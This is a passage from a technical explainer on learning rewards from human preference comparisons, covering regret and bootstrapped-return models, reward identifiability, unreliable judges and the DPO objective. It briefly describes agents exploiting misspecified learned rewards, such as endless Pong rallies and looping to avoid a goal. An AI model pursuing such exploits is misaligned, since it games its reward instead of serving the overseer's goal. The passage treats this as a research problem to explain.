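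Luck can also make the scores disagree. A two-dollar lottery ticket with a one-in-ten-million chance of a million dollars is worth ten cents on average, so buying it has a regret of $1.90 whether or not it wins. A clip in which the ticket wins has a far higher partial return and bootstrapped return than one in which the agent keeps its two dollars. Knox and colleagues count this against partial return because buying the ticket was a bad decision. But an overseer who prefers the winning clip is right that a million dollars is better than two. An agent that learns the value of the prize from the overseer, and the odds from experience, won't buy tickets. The overseer's preference is misleading only if the program treats it as a judgment of the decision to buy.

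In Marklund and Van Roy's main example, which is about false beliefs, an overseer wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. For a numerical version, suppose there is a row of ten squares with a treasure worth 20 on the last square, and each step subtracts 1 from the reward. The robot starts on the second square. In clip A it takes one step left, to the end of the row, and in clip B it takes two steps right. The overseer may wrongly believe that the row wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. If that were true, clip A would bring the robot within one step of the treasure.

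| Score | Clip A (left) | Clip B (right) | Preferred clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | A |
| Regret, correct belief | 2 | 0 | B |
| Regret, false belief | 0 | 4 | A |
| Bootstrapped return, correct belief | 10 | 12 | B |
| Bootstrapped return, false belief | 18 | 14 | A |

Under partial return, the overseer's beliefs make no difference, and clip A scores higher only because it is shorter. Under the other two scores, the choice depends on what the overseer expects to happen next, which seems closer to how people judge.

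### Predicting people's answers

Knox and colleagues tested which score fits people better by having subjects recruited online compare clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either ended the run. Each move had a reward of −1 or −2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The subjects learned these rewards as dollar amounts and practised driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing data from people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 subjects.

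They then used the cross-entropy loss from the previous section to measure how well each model predicted answers held back for testing. Each model used the true reward, and they fitted only the reward's scale.

| Model | Test loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

(The last column converts each loss into a geometric average, and is approximate because subjects could also answer "same".)

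Regret is a better model of the subjects' preferences than partial return, though neither predicts individual answers well. A more direct check supports this. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, subjects tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, with a correlation of about 0.3.

The choice of model also affected the rewards the researchers learned from the answers. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often. Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data specifically to help the partial return model, so the comparison wasn't biased against it. Without this extra data, the partial return model's policies did worse than driving at random.

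However, the study used only one grid world. Its subjects had been taught the reward and had practised the task, so they could recognise good driving much more easily than an overseer watching an unfamiliar robot could. They could not have judged regret exactly, though, because the researchers made the best route hard to work out from most squares. The task also involved no chance, so regret equalled the value of the starting position minus the sum of the reward earned and the value of the final position. The results are good evidence that people take the start and end of a clip into account, but they can't show whether people would blame an agent for a bad decision that turned out well by luck, such as buying a winning lottery ticket.

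### Mistaking advantage for reward

Programs built on partial return have worked well, which is puzzling if people judge by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. Such a program fits a function whose sum over each clip explains the overseer's choices. Negated regret is also a sum over the steps of a clip, but of optimal advantages. If the overseer judges by regret, the program therefore learns an approximation of the optimal advantage and uses it as the reward.

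The can-collecting robot shows the difference. If it works for ever with $\gamma = 0.9$, its options on a low battery are as follows.

| Action | Expected reward | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.5 | −1.12 |
| Wait | 1 | −0.24 |
| Recharge | 0 | 0 |

In the previous section, an owner who compared clips by partial return ranked waiting above recharging. An owner who compares them by regret ranks recharging first, because recharging is the best action.

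Using the exact advantage as the reward in the same environment leaves the same policies optimal as under the true reward, whatever discount factor the algorithm uses. The best action in every state earns 0 and all others earn less, so no policy can earn more than 0 in total, and a policy that always takes the best action earns exactly 0. Learning may be easier, since the agent gets immediate feedback on whether it chose well. In 100 small grid worlds, a standard algorithm learned faster from an approximate advantage function than from the true reward. In principle the agent doesn't need reinforcement learning, because it could take the action with the highest advantage in each state.

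But an advantage function depends on the environment as well as the goal. Suppose the robot's charger stops working. With the true reward, the robot would learn to wait for cans and earn 1 per step. With the old advantages as its reward, it would stay plugged in forever, because that still earns 0 and waiting earns −0.24.

Errors in the fit can also cause problems in tasks that end, because comparing clips of equal length doesn't reveal a constant added to every step. Suppose each move has a reward of −1 and the run ends at a goal. Bumping into a wall then has an advantage of −1. If the fitted function is 1.5 too high everywhere, each bump gives the agent 0.5, which it can collect forever by never reaching the goal. More generally, an undiscounted agent will avoid ending the run if some loop back to the same state has a positive total, and will seek to end it if every loop has a negative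 total.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs in small deterministic grid worlds. Treating the fitted function as a reward gave a different result from taking its highest-scoring action in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the function's total around the best loop correctly predicted which approach would do better. Extending the clips past the end of the run with zero-reward steps brought the highest value in each state closer to 0 but did not remove the problem.

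The 2023 paper reinterprets the training of chatbots in the same way. People compare two replies to the same message, and training then treats each reply as a complete task, even if it is part of a longer conversation. This amounts to setting $\gamma = 0$, which is hard to justify if the fitted function is a reward. If it is an advantage, it already includes a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, so looking further ahead would change nothing. Knox and Stone made a similar argument for TAMER. Both arguments are weak in that they hold only if the people giving feedback can foresee those effects.

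### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy object to regret for this reason. In the treasure example, an overseer who believes the row wraps around sees nothing wrong with stepping left. An agent that knows the row doesn't wrap, and assumes the overseer knows this too, can explain the overseer's answers only by a large reward at the left end. The agent will then go there instead of to the treasure.

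Under the bootstrapped return, the agent can attribute the same answers to a mistaken $V$. It fits $r$ and $V$ together and then discards $V$. It can tell them apart because $r$ counts at every step of a clip and $V$ only at the end. If the overseer likes clips that finish at the left end, but not clips that pass through it and finish elsewhere, being at the left end isn't a reward in itself. Similarly, a chess player whose only goal is to win may favour clips in which the opponent loses a queen, so the captured queen belongs in $V$.

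Marklund and Van Roy support this with two axioms that link the overseer's preferences between clips to their preferences between futures that never end.

- Reward representation: some reward function expresses the overseer's preferences between futures, including gambles between them. One future is at least as good as another exactly when the difference between their expected discounted returns is zero or positive in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The future with the higher average reward therefore wins, and the bias, the extra reward from a good start, breaks ties.
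- Alignment: the overseer has in mind one policy and one way the environment works, and imagines every clip continuing in this way. The overseer prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the first clip with its imagined continuation to the second with its own. In this imagined world, the long-run fraction of time spent in each state must not depend on where the continuation starts.

The Alignment Theorem has two parts. First, if both axioms hold, there are functions $r$ and $V$ such that the overseer always prefers the clip with the higher bootstrapped return. Second, for any such $r$ and $V$, $r$ alone represents the overseer's preferences between whole futures, so the agent can discard $V$.

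To see why such a pair exists, let $\bar r$ be the average reward that the overseer expects in the long run, which is the same after every clip. Subtracting it from each reward keeps the sum over an endless future finite, so a clip and its continuation are worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \bigl[r(s_t,a_t) - \bar r\bigr] + V(s_k),$$

where $V(s_k)$ is the expected total of later rewards, each measured relative to $\bar r$. The overseer's beliefs affect only $V$ and $\bar r$. Subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the ranking of endless futures, so even false beliefs leave the goal intact.

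The condition on long-run behaviour excludes some important cases. For example, it fails if the overseer thinks that a crash would permanently disable the car, while a car that avoids the crash would keep driving, because what happens in the clip then changes the average reward for ever. The theorem also assumes that the overseer sees the states that matter.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea with two simulated overseers on a 5 × 5 grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the same corner and stay there, but one believed that the grid wrapped around. The program recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short clips, a lot for 25 squares, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the overseer's estimates of the future varied more from state to state, and faster when both clips ended in the same state, because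 the estimates then cancelled out.

The method separates goals from beliefs only if overseers judge by bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy's results for unlimited comparisons show what happens when the program assumes a different score from the one the overseer uses. In the table, "yes" means the learned reward matches the overseer's goal, and "not always" means it may not. Where overseers judge by regret, the results assume the agent knows how the environment works.

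| How the overseer judges | Read as partial return | Read as regret | Read as bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, false beliefs | Not always | Not always | Not always |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Reading answers as bootstrapped return is the safest choice, because it works whenever one of the others does. It includes partial return as the special case where $V$ is 0 everywhere. But if the overseer grades decisions using false beliefs, those beliefs end up in the learned reward whichever model the program uses. Marklund and Van Roy don't test which score people use. They cite Christiano and colleagues' observation that learned rewards anticipate later reward, but that observation came from synthetic answers based on partial return, so it is weak evidence about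 people.

### What overseers believe about the agent

Regret also assumes that the agent will act optimally after the clip. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if the overseer prefers it for this reason and the trained car steers imperfectly, the car may go over the edge. Dandekar and colleagues replace the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy the overseer expects the agent to follow. In their view, this expectation should ideally match what the agent can do after training. They prove that if the overseer misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$, the trained policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in expected return. The proof assumes error-free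 comparisons of single steps and a policy that can store a separate action for every state.

A simulation on a 7 × 7 grid with cliffs varied how often the agent acted at random and how often the simulated overseer believed it did. When the agent never acted at random, its average return was 7.92 if the overseer knew this, and between 1.71 and 3.49 if the overseer expected random actions. When the agent acted at random half the time, the return was −7.36 if the overseer knew this, and −8.45 if the overseer expected no random actions. A correct belief gave the highest return at three of the four noise levels. At the other level, 10% random actions, the return was higher when the overseer expected none.

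Dandekar and colleagues also ran a study in which people compared clips of a simulated car driving either faster or more cautiously. Before comparing the clips, one group of 46 watched the car drive well, another 46 watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third 46 watched nothing. Those who had seen the crashes chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. Watching a crash might make people more cautious about driving in general, but those who saw the crashes also wrote less favourably about the car's abilities.

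The model behind *SP3O* lies between partial return and regret. It adds up the discounted rewards in a clip, but replaces the last step's reward with the overseer's rough estimate of how much reward the current policy will receive from there on. The overseer needs to know only how the agent they are watching is likely to continue, not the best policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this estimate has a weight of 0.96 in a five-step clip and 0.61 in a 50-step clip. Longer clips therefore depend less on the estimate, but an overseer with limited time can watch fewer of them. In tests with a simulated running robot, the best clip length increased with the total number of steps the overseer could watch. All the overseers in these experiments were programs, so the results don't show that people judge this way.

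### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can also try to make people's answers fit the preference model the researchers have chosen. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a version of the delivery task. Displaying each clip's partial return or regret next to it made people's answers follow that score more closely, even though nobody told them to use it. This isn't practical, because calculating either score requires the reward to be known already.

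Teaching people to calculate one of the scores also had a clear effect, with ten subjects per group. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues moved newly trained subjects to a different game, training in partial return carried over but training in regret did not. They suspect that calculating regret had tired people out. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because untrained subjects fitted regret better than trained ones fitted partial return. A closer fit did not guarantee a better reward. In the original game, answers from people trained in partial return led to comparatively poor policies, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to information that such answers cannot contain.

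Rewording the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them slightly, but not significantly, towards regret. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to pick the clip in which better things happen. That instruction resembles the question about outcomes, so it may have made the contractors' answers fit partial return better than people's answers usually would.

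Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to separate judgements of decisions from judgements of outcomes in a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. They tested two new questions, but neither moved answers significantly towards the intended score. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to rewards and final positions, but it moved answers significantly towards regret. It is still unclear whether people normally blame an agent for a lucky gamble. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that researchers might deliberately collect both kinds of judgement, since judgements of outcomes show that winning the lottery is better than losing, and judgements of decisions that buying a ticket is a mistake.

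## What comparisons leave undecided about the reward

Even if researchers knew exactly how overseers score clips and could ask them for unlimited comparisons, several reward functions might still fit all the answers equally well.

Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat the data as a function $f$ of the true reward, and whatever researchers want to compute from the reward as another function $g$. The data are sufficient if

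$$f(r_1) = f(r_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(r_1) = g(r_2)$$

for all rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$. If the aim is to find an optimal policy, two rewards with the same optimal policies are interchangeable, however different their numbers. Knox and colleagues build this into their definition of an identifiable preference model. Unlimited comparisons that follow the model must always lead to a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

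### Differences that don't matter

As with utilities, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. It does change the Bradley–Terry probabilities if they are given by $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between the two options and $\beta$ measures how consistent the overseer is. But these probabilities depend only on the product $\beta\Delta$, so a program that doesn't know $\beta$ can't determine whether the rewards are large and the overseer is careless, or the rewards are small and the overseer is careful.

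Potential shaping is a less obvious harmless change. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state, with 0 for any state that ends the run, and changes the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and one state has a potential of 10 while its neighbours have 0. Entering that state now earns an extra 9, and leaving it on the next step costs 10, which is worth 9 at the time of entry. The detour gains nothing. Over a whole run, all the added terms cancel except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state and so is the same for every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

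### A constant that reverses the goal

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless in some tasks but seriously harmful in others. Suppose a robot gets −1 for each step on dry ground and −4 for each step through mud until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward changes these to +1 and −2.

| | Original reward | Reward plus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clip of two dry steps | −2 | 2 |
| Clip of one dry and one muddy step | −5 | −1 |
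| Chance that the overseer prefers the dry clip | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Return from reaching the goal in three dry steps ($\gamma = 0.9$) | −2.71 | 2.71 |
| Return from wandering on dry ground for ever ($\gamma = 0.9$) | −10 | 10 |

The robot hurries to the goal with the original reward and stays away forever with the other, but comparisons of equal-length clips can't distinguish them. In Knox and colleagues' experiments with grid worlds that end at a goal, programs that assumed partial return performed catastrophically badly unless the researchers corrected for this ambiguity.

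The constant is harmless if every run has the same length, because every run then gains the same amount. It is also harmless in tasks that never end, because adding $c$ to each step raises every return by $c/(1-\gamma)$. This shift is a case of potential shaping, with $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. If a run can end, the potential of the final state has to be 0, so a harmless version of the change in the table would add 20 instead of 2 to the step that reaches the goal, to make up for the extra 2 the robot no longer collects on each later step.

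Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes, and Knox and colleagues suggest that the problem partly explains why this practice is so common. Another solution is to extend clips past the end of the task with steps that earn nothing. A constant of 2 per step then adds 2 to a two-step clip that reaches the goal on its first step, but 4 to one that doesn't reach it, so the overseer's answers depend on the constant. Judgements of regret depend on it too, since a constant that changes which actions are best also changes each clip's regret.

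### Why an overseer who never errs reveals less

Knox and colleagues give an example in which an agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some amount. If the win is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the win is 9, it is worth −0.5 and the agent should refuse. In both cases, an overseer who compares the outcomes by partial return without error ranks the win first, the sure 0 second and the loss last, so the rankings can't show whether the agent should gamble.

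An overseer who makes mistakes can reveal more. Suppose the overseer follows the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Comparison | Win of 11 | Win of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the sure 0 to the loss | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Prefers the win to the sure 0 | 75.0% | 71.1% |

The agent should gamble if the second percentage is higher than the first. In this model, mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward grows, so their frequency measures the difference. With $\beta = 1$ the answers still contain this information in principle, but extracting it would take a very large number of them, because the overseer would prefer the sure 0 to the loss 99.995% of the time and the win to the sure 0 either 99.998% or 99.988% of the time.

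Inferring the sizes of the rewards this way relies on the overseer's mistakes having exactly the pattern that the model assumes, as Skalse and colleagues stress. If the overseer gave the wrong answer 10% of the time regardless of the difference in reward, both rows of the table would read 90% and the sizes would remain unknown.

It is more dependable to ask the overseer to compare the gamble itself with the sure 0. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives utilities from such choices. Skalse and colleagues proved that preferences between lotteries over whole runs in an environment leave open only the reward's scale, a restricted kind of potential shaping, and the rewards for steps that can never happen. None of these affects the optimal policy in that environment.

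Overseers who judge by regret are in effect comparing lotteries, because they judge the decision to gamble rather than its result. Knox and colleagues proved that regret comparisons always determine which policies are optimal, whether or not the overseers make mistakes in comparing. The proof assumes that the overseers have correct beliefs about the odds and the best policy.

The sizes of rewards matter even when nothing is left to chance. Suppose a robot can leave a building by one step with a reward of −4 or by two ordinary steps. An overseer who compares single steps without error prefers an ordinary step whether its reward is −1 or −3. But the two-step route is better in the first case, with a total of −2, and worse in the second, with a total of −6. Knox and colleagues show how to build such an example for clips of any fixed length.

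### Clip length and the discount factor

Comparisons of single steps can't show how much an overseer discounts the future, because the first reward in a clip has a weight of 1 whatever $\gamma$ is. In an earlier example, an agent could take a reward of 3 now or 5 three steps later. Single-step comparisons could show how much better the 5 is than the 3, but not whether $\gamma$ is above about 0.843, as it must be for the agent to do better by waiting.

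Comparing longer clips can help determine $\gamma$. Suppose an overseer who discounts rewards within a clip compares two four-step clips, one that earns 3 on its first step and one that earns 5 on its last. The chance that the overseer prefers the later reward is about 66% at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 39% at $\gamma = 0.8$. But the usual formula leaves out discounting, so programs that use it never estimate $\gamma$. Knox and colleagues point out that comparisons also leave $\gamma$ arbitrary in the best-known systems for training chatbots, where each clip is a single reply.

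Skalse and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to contradict all this. They proved that unlimited noisy comparisons of segments determine the reward for every possible step exactly, with no constant left over. The results are compatible because Skalse and colleagues take $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as known and allow segments of different lengths, including a segment with no steps at all. An empty segment has a return of 0, so if $P$ is the probability that the overseer prefers a single step to nothing, the reward for that step is

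$$r = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a step that earns −1 beats the empty segment 27% of the time and a step that earns +1 beats it 73% of the time, so the comparison now reveals the constant shift. Comparing one step with two would also reveal it, if asking an overseer to choose between a step and nothing seems too strange.

The table lists what remains undecided about the reward after unlimited comparisons by partial return, or by full return for whole runs, assuming $\gamma$ is known. The last column refers to the environment in which the comparisons were made.

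| What the overseer compares | What stays open | Enough to find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-length segments, with Bradley–Terry noise | At least a constant added to every step | Not always, if runs vary in length |
| Segments of any length, with Bradley–Terry noise | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Whole runs, with Bradley–Terry noise | Rewards for unreachable steps, and shaping with equal potentials at all starting states | Yes |
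| Segments of any length, without mistakes | Rewards for impossible steps, the scale and sometimes much more | Not always |

Comparisons of whole runs leave more about the reward undecided than comparisons of segments of any length, because the potentials at intermediate states cancel. If all runs start from states with the same potential, shaping changes every return by the same amount, so it can't affect a comparison. It can't affect the best policy either.

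When comparisons contain no mistakes, what they leave undecided about the reward depends on the environment. If one step earns exactly as much as two others together, the tie fixes the ratio of their rewards. In other environments, the comparisons are consistent with any change to the rewards that keeps their order and leaves zeros at zero. These results assume unlimited data, so they don't show how many comparisons a program needs in practice.

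### Learning from people who discount hyperbolically

Inferring a person's goal from their behaviour also requires an assumption about how they discount. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. The rewards are −1 for buying the membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits afterwards and 0 for going home. The person weights a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+t)$.

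Before buying, the full plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so it beats going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home is better. What happens next depends on how the person deals with this change of mind:

- A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises.
- A naive person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home.
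- A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys the membership.

Suppose a program assumes geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$. The true rewards would then make the full plan worth $-1 - 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9$, so they can't explain why anyone would skip the exercise. To explain the naive person's behaviour as optimal, the program has to infer that exercise is more unpleasant or less beneficial than it really is. It must also infer that buying a membership and not using it is at least as good as going straight home, as if the person liked paying for it, so an agent trained on this reward might buy its owner memberships.

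Knowing how the person discounts solves only part of the problem. Skalse and Abate study people who choose better actions more often, in tasks that always end. They find that if the person's weight on the next step, relative to the current one, differs from an agent's $\gamma$, then in nearly every environment the person's behaviour doesn't determine the agent's optimal policy. For any reward, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies for the agent. The gym-goer's relative weight is 1/2, so this result covers every $\gamma$ except 0.5. For 0.5, the same thing happens in at least some environments.

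The result also applies to people who discount geometrically with a different $\gamma$ from the agent's. In the earlier example of potential shaping, entering a state earned an extra 9 and leaving it cost 10. A person with $\gamma = 0.9$ is indifferent to this change, so their behaviour can't reveal it. For an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$, the change adds $9 - 9.9 = -0.9$ to the value of entering and then leaving the state, which may be enough to make the agent avoid it. Some similar changes to the reward also leave a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour unchanged, although no simple formula describes them.

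Even if a program had learned the gym-goer's reward exactly, someone would still have to decide whether the agent should follow the gym-goer's earlier plan or their current wish to go home.

### Taking a learned reward to a new environment

One reason to learn a reward instead of copying behaviour is that the goal should stay the same when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues show that many kinds of data can't guarantee this, even when the data determine the optimal policy in the original environment.

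The earlier gamble earns 11 for a win and −10 for a loss, so at even odds its average reward is 0.5. The average stays the same if the two numbers are swapped, so that winning earns −10 and losing earns 11. The true and swapped rewards give the same expected return for every action, and so the same best policy. But if the chance of winning rises to 90%, the gamble is worth 8.9 under the true reward and −7.9 under the swapped one, so an agent with the swapped reward would refuse a good bet.

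More generally, suppose the probabilities of the next states change for some set of actions. For any numbers we choose as the expected rewards of those actions in the new environment, some reward function produces them there and still matches the true reward's averages in the original environment. The proof solves two linear equations for each action, one for the old probabilities and one for the new. These equations always have a solution because the two probability distributions are different.

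This affects any data that depends only on the expected returns of actions, including an optimal agent's behaviour and judgements of regret. An overseer who judges the decision to gamble gives the same answers under both versions of the reward. Comparisons by partial return are different because the overseer sees the win and the loss as separate clips, and the answers show which is better. These comparisons can determine the rewards for both winning and losing, which remain correct when the odds change.

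Regret therefore has an advantage in the environment where the comparisons take place and a disadvantage elsewhere, which supports Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' suggestion to collect judgements of both decisions and outcomes. However, the negative result would not hold in the same form if the reward could depend only on the current state and action, and not on the next state. Even comparisons of outcomes give no information about the reward for steps that were impossible in the old environment but are possible in the new one. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments to narrow down the candidate rewards.

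### Inattentive and unreliable judges

So far we have assumed that overseers judge every pair with the same care, but real overseers may not. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why their answers might split evenly. Two replies from a chatbot may be equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that is hard to notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent explanation. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

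Xing's model replaces the difference in reward $\Delta$ with

$$\eta + \beta\Delta,$$

where $\beta$ is the attention that overseers give to the difference and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as favouring the longer reply. Both can vary from pair to pair. An even split requires only that $\eta + \beta\Delta = 0$. This holds if the replies are equally good and there is no default. It also holds if one reply is better by 5, attention is 0.2 and a default of −1 favours the worse reply. In fact any reward function fits any set of choice probabilities if the defaults are free to vary. Ruling out defaults helps less than one might hope, because every reward that agrees with the majority on each pair then fits, given suitable levels of attention.

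Differences in attention can also reverse a ranking even when most overseers are right about every pair. The table adapts an example from Xing in which reply A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Overseers easily see what is wrong with C when they compare it with B, but not when they compare it with A. There are no defaults, and researchers ask about each pair equally often.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Overseers who choose the better reply | Fitted model's prediction |
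|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

No scores can match all three percentages. With C's score set to 0, the best fit gives A about 0.98 and B about 1.11, so B ranks highest. More answers of the same kind would only increase the program's confidence in this result.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes what the program does in such cases. The program finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest on average to the real ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so the learned reward can depend on which pairs the researchers asked about.

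A perfect fit doesn't prove that the scores measure quality either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if the preferred and rejected replies to each prompt come independently from two fixed sources. Researchers sometimes build data this way, by labelling one model's replies as good and another's as bad. If the first model is three times as likely as the second to produce a reply, that reply gets a score of $\log 3$, or about 1.1, regardless of its quality. The scores for each prompt also include a constant that the comparisons don't determine.

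When overseers are less attentive, researchers need more answers to find out which of two replies is better, even if they know how inattentive the overseers are. Xing proved that the number needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(\beta\Delta)^2$ when $\beta\Delta$ is small. A tenth of the attention therefore requires about a hundred times as many answers, and with no attention, no number is enough. Helping overseers notice a difference may be more useful than collecting more answers.

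Xing tested for inconsistencies like the one in the table using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two language models. No set of scores could account for about 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). This is evidence that a single score per model doesn't fully describe the votes. It is only weak evidence of inattention, because the votes pool different people and prompts, and Xing acknowledges that pooling can create the same pattern.

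Some judges may consistently choose the worse option, through malice or because they misread the instructions. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each judge a trust value that multiplies the difference in reward between the two options. The program learns the trust values and the reward together, and reverses a judge's answers if that judge's trust value is negative. If the judges' comparisons overlap enough, the answers determine both the trust values and the reward except for a constant, a scale and a sign. Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves the probability of each answer unchanged, so the program could learn the exact opposite of the goal and give honest judges negative trust values.

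Hosseini and colleagues choose the sign by assuming that reliable judges outnumber hostile ones. Their program starts with a reward of 0 everywhere and equal trust in every judge, so the majority decides the direction of the first update. It found the right sign in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable judges and one hostile one, but in none of the runs with one reliable judge and three hostile ones. When it started with a large random reward instead, it found the right sign in only 36% of the runs with three reliable judges.

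## The objective used to train language models

Developers train language models on people's comparisons of two replies to the same message, like those made by visitors to Chatbot Arena. The training objective is the discounted sum from the first section, with almost all of its dependence on time removed and a penalty added.

### One reply, one reward

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, so it is already a policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of training it on human preferences. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good replies. They then sample two replies to each of many prompts, ask people which is better, and fit a reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model is often a copy of the language model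 with an extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a complete reply $y$. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce replies with a high learned reward.

The whole reply counts as one action, and the run ends after it. The return is therefore just the reward $r(x,y)$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ has no effect. Researchers call such a one-step problem a contextual bandit.

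If only expected reward mattered, the best policy would always answer each prompt with the reply that had the highest learned reward $r$. But $r$ is an estimate, reliable only for replies like the ones people compared. In Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment, a reward network trained only on early clips led the agent to play endless rallies. Developers of language models typically work from a fixed set of comparisons, which carries a similar risk, so they penalise the model for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after the first round of fine-tuning. The penalty also keeps the replies varied.

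### The penalty and the best policy

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

It is 0 if the two policies give every reply the same probability, and positive otherwise. The objective is then

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\bigr],$$

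where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. (The previous section used the same letter for an overseer's consistency.)

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, with learned rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each half the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, three policies compare as follows:

| Chance of the better reply | Expected reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
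| 50% (the reference policy) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The policy in the middle row is the best possible. To see why, define for any prompt

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

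Substituting this for $r$ in the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ for each prompt. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of 0 only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. In the example, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is $e^2 \approx 7.39$ for the better reply and 1 for the other, so the better reply has probability 7.39/8.39, or about 88%, under $\pi^*$.

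With $\beta = 1$, the trained model would give the better reply a probability of 73%, which is also the share of overseers who prefer it under the Bradley–Terry model. So when the reference policy gives two replies equal probability, a $\beta$ below 1 raises the better reply's probability above the share of overseers who prefer it.

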